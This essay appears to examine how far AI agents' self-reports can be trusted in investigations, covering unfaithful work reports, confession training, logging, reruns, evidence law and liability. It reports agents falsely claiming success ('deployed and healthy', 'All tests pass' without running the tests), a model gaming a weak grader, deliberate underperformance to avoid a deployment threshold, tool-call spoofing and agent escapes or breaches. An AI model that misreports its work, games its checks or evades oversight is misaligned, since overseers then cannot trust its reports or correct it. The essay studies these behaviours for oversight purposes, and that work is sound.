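Across 2,327 sessions the median repair index was zero, so reports weren't generally closer to the plan than to the log. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Reports tended to be closer to the log when agents followed their plans, and closer to the abandoned plans when agents departed furthest from them. The lengths of the plans, logs and reports explained little of this pattern. Some of it might come from plans and reports being misclassified in the same way, because the researchers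 sorted both by their wording but sorted logged actions by tool and command.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich can't say why reports lean toward the plan. One possibility is that the agent can still reread the plan in the transcript while writing its report.

### False claims and a deployment that hadn't happened

A short report can still be accurate. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports against the records of the work and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. These reports also came from SWE-chat, so the two studies aren't independent.

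Yang and colleagues examined 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Outright cheating seems to be less common. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent setups on small coding tasks with a tempting shortcut, and most of them never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut.

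In one case, an agent submitted a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The records contained a healthy result, but it was for an older version of the code. Later checks showed that the old version was still running and the new one hadn't started.

In another case, a user had errors about missing database tables. The agent added setup code and explained that it ensured the tables would exist before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server, got the same errors and complained. The agent then examined its code again and found that it discarded every database command because each block of commands began with a comment. The agent's first explanation described what the code was meant to do. The agent reached the right explanation by rereading the code, as another programmer could have done.

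Automated checks can accept such claims when the evidence doesn't support them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether logs supported agents' claims, then judged 99 of the claims by hand. The model accepted 66 and the human coder only 36. One unsupported claim was "All tests pass", from an agent that had searched through the test files but never run them. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. Yang and colleagues had more success with a detector that compares each claim with the record. It caught 87% of unfaithful claims, while a strong model that was only prompted to find them caught 60%.

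Agents can often answer questions about things their reports leave out. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, stopped agents at several points in 37 coding tasks and asked about their work so far:

| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The agent itself | 93.6% |
| A model that read the full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |
| A model that read only the agent's reports and the user's instructions | 52.0% |

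For example, one agent had noticed that changing a password could cause a server error for some users on another device, but its reports didn't convey this. Asking the agent is clearly better than relying on its reports, though reading the full record works about as well as asking.

This near tie doesn't show that agents lack first-person access to their reasons. Xu and colleagues wrote their questions from the record and kept only those that someone with the full record could at least partly answer. If an agent had a reason it never wrote down, no question would have covered it.

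### Training a model to confess

People usually ask a model for an explanation when they suspect that something went wrong, and the model may have learned to hide such problems. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to fix this in a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a model now well behind the best. After answering, the model receives a request for a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubtful judgment calls. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep its reward for cheating and get another for admitting it.

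In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the average probability that the model broke its instructions and then didn't confess was 4.4%. This seems to be a share of all cases, not of violations, so interpreting it requires knowing how often the model misbehaved. The model would have failed to confess to one violation in ten if it broke instructions in 44% of cases, but to four in ten if it broke them in 11%.

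One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. A weak model graded both the letters and the confessions. The model being trained labeled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" even when the counts were wrong, which fooled the grader. As training continued, the model got better at fooling the grader, but it also confessed more often, eventually in nearly all cases where it had failed.

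Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that training favors honest confessions because honesty is easier than lying. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so tricking the grader is the better strategy. If a lie in the confession also works 50% of the time, but an admission with clear evidence convinces the grader 90% of the time, the model does better by admitting what it did. The argument is weaker when the model falsely claims that nothing went wrong, because a grader that missed the fault in the answer may also miss it when checking the confession.

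Models also admit what they did more readily than why they did it. In one test, the model had a motive to do badly because it had read that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. After confession training, it often admitted giving wrong answers without saying that it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider these borderline cases, but an investigator would want to know the motive.

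They also suggest that a model may confess more accurately than an outsider could, because it has the same weights as when it acted and can attend to its earlier activations. They haven't tested this, but they propose checking whether a model's confessions are more accurate for its own transcripts than for another model's. The letter doesn't help answer this, because anyone can count the words in a sentence.

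### What an inquiry needs to find out

An inquiry into an agent's action has to establish what happened, why it happened, who is accountable for it and what to fix. Different evidence is useful for each of these.

| | What happened | Why | Who must answer | What to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The best source, if it is complete | Shows what the agent had read | Can show who authorized the agent and set its limits | Shows where a check could have stopped the action |
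| Saved reasoning | Useful only alongside the log | Gives a reason from before the action, which a rerun can test | Can show whose instructions the agent cited | May reveal a misreading or a bad instruction |
| Rerun with the same weights | Can't establish it | Shows how likely the action was and which inputs mattered | Can help to separate the operator's contribution from the model's | Can test a proposed fix |
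| Preserved cache | Adds little | Can reveal influences that the text doesn't explain | Might reveal tampering | Rarely needed |
| The model's own account | Suggests what to look for in the log | Suggests explanations to test | Adds little | May point to a problem that nobody had considered |

Good logs exist for some agents. *AgentLogs* (2026) collects logs from coding agents on GitHub. Each log contains the user's request, the agent's reasoning text, and every tool call with its result. The finished code contains none of this, so anyone who wants to know why the agent failed has to read the log.

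The log should come from the software that carried out the actions, and the agent shouldn't be able to change it. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cites a review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test. The review found "tool-call spoofing" in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, propose digitally signing each set of logs. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the record since a particular system signed it. It doesn't show that the record is complete or true, and it can't stop anyone from deleting it.

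An agent can also record its purpose as it acts. In *EPISTEME* (2026), agents had to declare a type for each tool call, such as collecting information, testing a hypothesis or changing something. Across 400 runs, agents immediately followed 73% of their declared changes with a check or test. A declared purpose can be wrong, but investigators can compare it with what the call did, and the agent can't adjust it later to suit the outcome.

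A preserved cache is useful mainly when a summary has replaced the original turns or someone has altered the activations. Otherwise, keeping the weights and the exact input takes less storage, and investigators can rebuild the cache from them if they need it.

Fixing the cause of a mistake may not be enough if the agent has saved information that came from it. Ding and colleagues found that research on agents focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on governing or undoing it, and they call rollback the rarest capability. An agent's explanation can add to this problem. If the shopping agent guessed that Smith had a large household and saved that guess in its memory file, it might keep buying too much food even after someone corrected the original order.

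### What a rerun can show

In a rerun, an investigator gives the same model the same input and sees what it does. Suppose an agent made an improper payment but doesn't make it in a rerun. If the agent had a 20% chance of making the payment, a single rerun would have an 80% chance of not reproducing it. So the different result doesn't show that the log is wrong or that the agent has changed.

Many reruns can show how likely the payment was. If the agent pays in a proportion $\hat{p}$ of $n$ reruns, the standard error of that estimate is

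$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

If the agent pays in 20 of 100 reruns, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the true probability of payment is probably between about 12% and 28%. If it never pays in 100 reruns, the probability could still be about 3%, because an agent with that probability has about a 5% chance of making no payments in 100 reruns ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$). At 3%, a service that handled 10,000 such tasks a day would make about 300 bad payments.

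Someone with the weights can also run the model once over the transcript to get the probability of each token the agent wrote. If a payment command had three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of that exact command was 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. But the agent might have made the same payment with a differently worded command, so repeated sampling better estimates how likely the payment was.

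Reruns can test an agent's later explanation as well as its written reasoning. Suppose the agent says it paid because of a reminder inserted by the harness, and it pays in 60 of 100 reruns with the reminder and 5 of 100 without. Ignoring sampling error, at most 5 of the 60 payments would have happened anyway, so at least 55, or 92%, depended on the reminder. This strongly supports the agent's explanation, but it can't prove that the original payment was one of the 55. It also doesn't show that the agent remembered the reminder's influence, since it may have read the reminder in the transcript and guessed.

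An investigator could also make 100 copies of the conversation and ask in each one why the agent paid. If 40 answers give the reminder as the main cause, 35 an urgent email and 25 a misread invoice, at least 60 of them are wrong. Even if all 100 answers agree, they could all be the same plausible guess.

These tests require the right model and input. A service may send a request to a different model version from the one the customer named, so Kainan and Hershman's log format has separate fields for the model requested and the model used. The investigator also needs the hidden reasoning, the settings and the original tool results. If the agent opens a web page in a rerun that it didn't open before, the investigator has no recorded result to give it.

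What a rerun tests also depends on where it starts. Starting just before the payment tests what the agent would do given everything it had already written, while starting from the user's first message tests how often the whole process leads to such a payment. If the payment is likely from the later point but rare from the first message, investigators should look at what happened in between.

Setting the sampling temperature to zero removes the random draws by making the software always select the most likely token. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that the output still isn't fully deterministic in practice. If the agent was using a higher temperature when it acted, running it again at zero also isn't a faithful rerun.

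### Refreshed memory and recorded recollection

American courts distinguish between a document that refreshes a witness's memory and one that is used in place of it. The distinction applies to models only by analogy, because they can't take an oath or be punished for lying under oath.

Rule 612 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence covers documents that witnesses use to refresh their memories. The witness still has to testify from memory. The other side can generally inspect the document, question the witness about it and put the relevant parts in evidence. If the witness used the document only before testifying, the other side has these rights only if the court decides that fairness requires them.

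Rule 803(5) applies when a witness can no longer remember something well enough to testify about it fully and accurately. A record can then be used in place of the memory if the witness once knew about the matter, made or adopted the record while the matter was fresh in their mind, and the record accurately reflects what they knew. The party relying on the record can read it aloud in court, but only the opposing party can have it admitted as an exhibit.

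Suppose a lawyer shows two store clerks, Ana and Ben, receipts they each wrote a year ago. Ana says, "Now I remember. The customer was in a hurry, and I charged him for the wrong coat." Ben says, "I don't remember this sale, but that's my handwriting, and I always wrote down the right price." Ana's receipt has revived her memory of the sale, but Ben has to rely on his receipt in place of a memory.

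Ana's memory is evidence separate from the receipt, so she might notice if someone had altered the receipt. A model that rebuilds its cache by rereading its transcript has no such separate memory. Like Ana's memory, the rebuilt states contain more than the written record, but they would match any alteration to the transcript, so the model couldn't use them to detect it.

The model is therefore usually more like Ben. Its saved reasoning is a record it made at the time, and it can read that record without otherwise remembering what the record describes. Even this comparison may be too generous, because Ben can vouch for his habit of writing down the right price, while a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it. Investigators so need other evidence that the record is accurate. Text that someone else inserted in the model's turn could meet the rule's conditions only if the model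 had adopted it at the time. The purposes that agents declare in *EPISTEME* fit the rule better, because the agent makes a separate record for each action while carrying it out.

A model that used an original cache could be more like Ana if something other than the text had affected its states. The injection experiments show that this can happen, but not that it is common when people ask agents about ordinary actions.

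Rule 612 also suggests that anyone who relies on a model's account in an inquiry should let the other side see what the model had read before giving it, including the harness's instructions and any hidden reasoning. Otherwise, nobody else can tell whether the account adds anything to the documents.

### Who answers for the act

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to Australia's healthcare system, but the incident became public only in September. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the company's apology to a parliamentary inquiry. He said that OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model goes online in a way it isn't supposed to, and that the company would support a legal duty to report such incidents. An apology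 from the agent would have meant little, since the agent couldn't change the company's monitoring or compensate anyone.

The inquiry delivered its final report on November 24. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) says that Recommendation 22 calls for legal frameworks that can hold people or companies accountable when agents do things those people or companies would otherwise be responsible for. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* notes that the report has more than 40 recommendations, none of which is law yet.

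This still leaves open which person or company should answer for the harm. If a shopping agent wastes a customer's money, the cause might be the developer's training, a reminder in the harness, the store's website or the customer's own instructions. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argues that developers are far too free to pass liability on to the organizations that deploy their systems, and that whoever is best able to prevent harm should be responsible for preventing it. The UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists incident reporting and liability among the gaps in the current rules in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

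Naming a responsible person in advance helps, but it doesn't settle who should be held accountable. Kainan and Hershman's format requires an accountable owner for every process. Suppose the owner is an employee who approved a mistaken payment after reading the agent's report, and a reminder the employee could never see caused the mistake. The employee would be on record as responsible, although the company that wrote the reminder was better placed to prevent the mistake.

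The European Union's AI Act includes duties to keep records and explain decisions. Systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, must be able to log events automatically. Their providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law requires otherwise. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. That date may no longer apply, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products.

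The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects them. The deployer has to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Because this duty falls on the deployer, passing on what the model said about itself might not be enough. An ordinary grocery agent probably isn't high-risk, so a customer like Smith couldn't rely on any of these duties.

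### Whether good records are enough

Neely argues that an agent's explanation is worth very little in a dispute. The people involved need to know who authorized the transaction, within what limits, and what happened. In a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow, an agent could make refunds under $25. An $18 refund went through, and software outside the model blocked one for $40. This showed that the limit worked, without anyone needing to know why the agent had attempted the larger refund. Neely wants such controls only for agents that spend money, commit a business to something or advise customers.

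This seems right about who is responsible. A company can owe a customer a refund whether or not its agent remembers the sale. Xu and colleagues' results also suggest that an outside reader with a full record can answer most factual questions roughly as well as the agent.

The argument is weaker for preventing the next mistake. Suppose the agent attempted the $40 refund because it misread a receipt, because a customer's message contained a hidden instruction, or because training had made it too eager to satisfy angry customers. The limit stops the refund in every case, but each cause needs a different fix. The log shows what the agent had read, and reruns can test the causes investigators think of. An agent with real access to its earlier states might identify a cause that investigators hadn't considered and that it had never written down.

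This would matter most to people who can't get the other evidence. A developer can rerun a model and study its activations, while a customer often has only the receipt and the agent's explanation. But the customer is the least able to check that explanation, so someone else would have to test how reliable such explanations are. The test would use actions with known causes and another model as a control.

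Suppose such tests found that when a hidden instruction caused an action, agents named it 80% of the time, and that they wrongly blamed one 5% of the time when there was none. If hidden instructions cause 10% of bad refunds, an agent that blames one is right with probability

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 64\%$$

If another model reading the same transcripts was right in only 50% of the real cases and wrong in 20% of the others, the equivalent figure would be about 22%. The agent's account would then justify searching the customer's messages first for a hidden instruction, but not accusing the customer before finding one.
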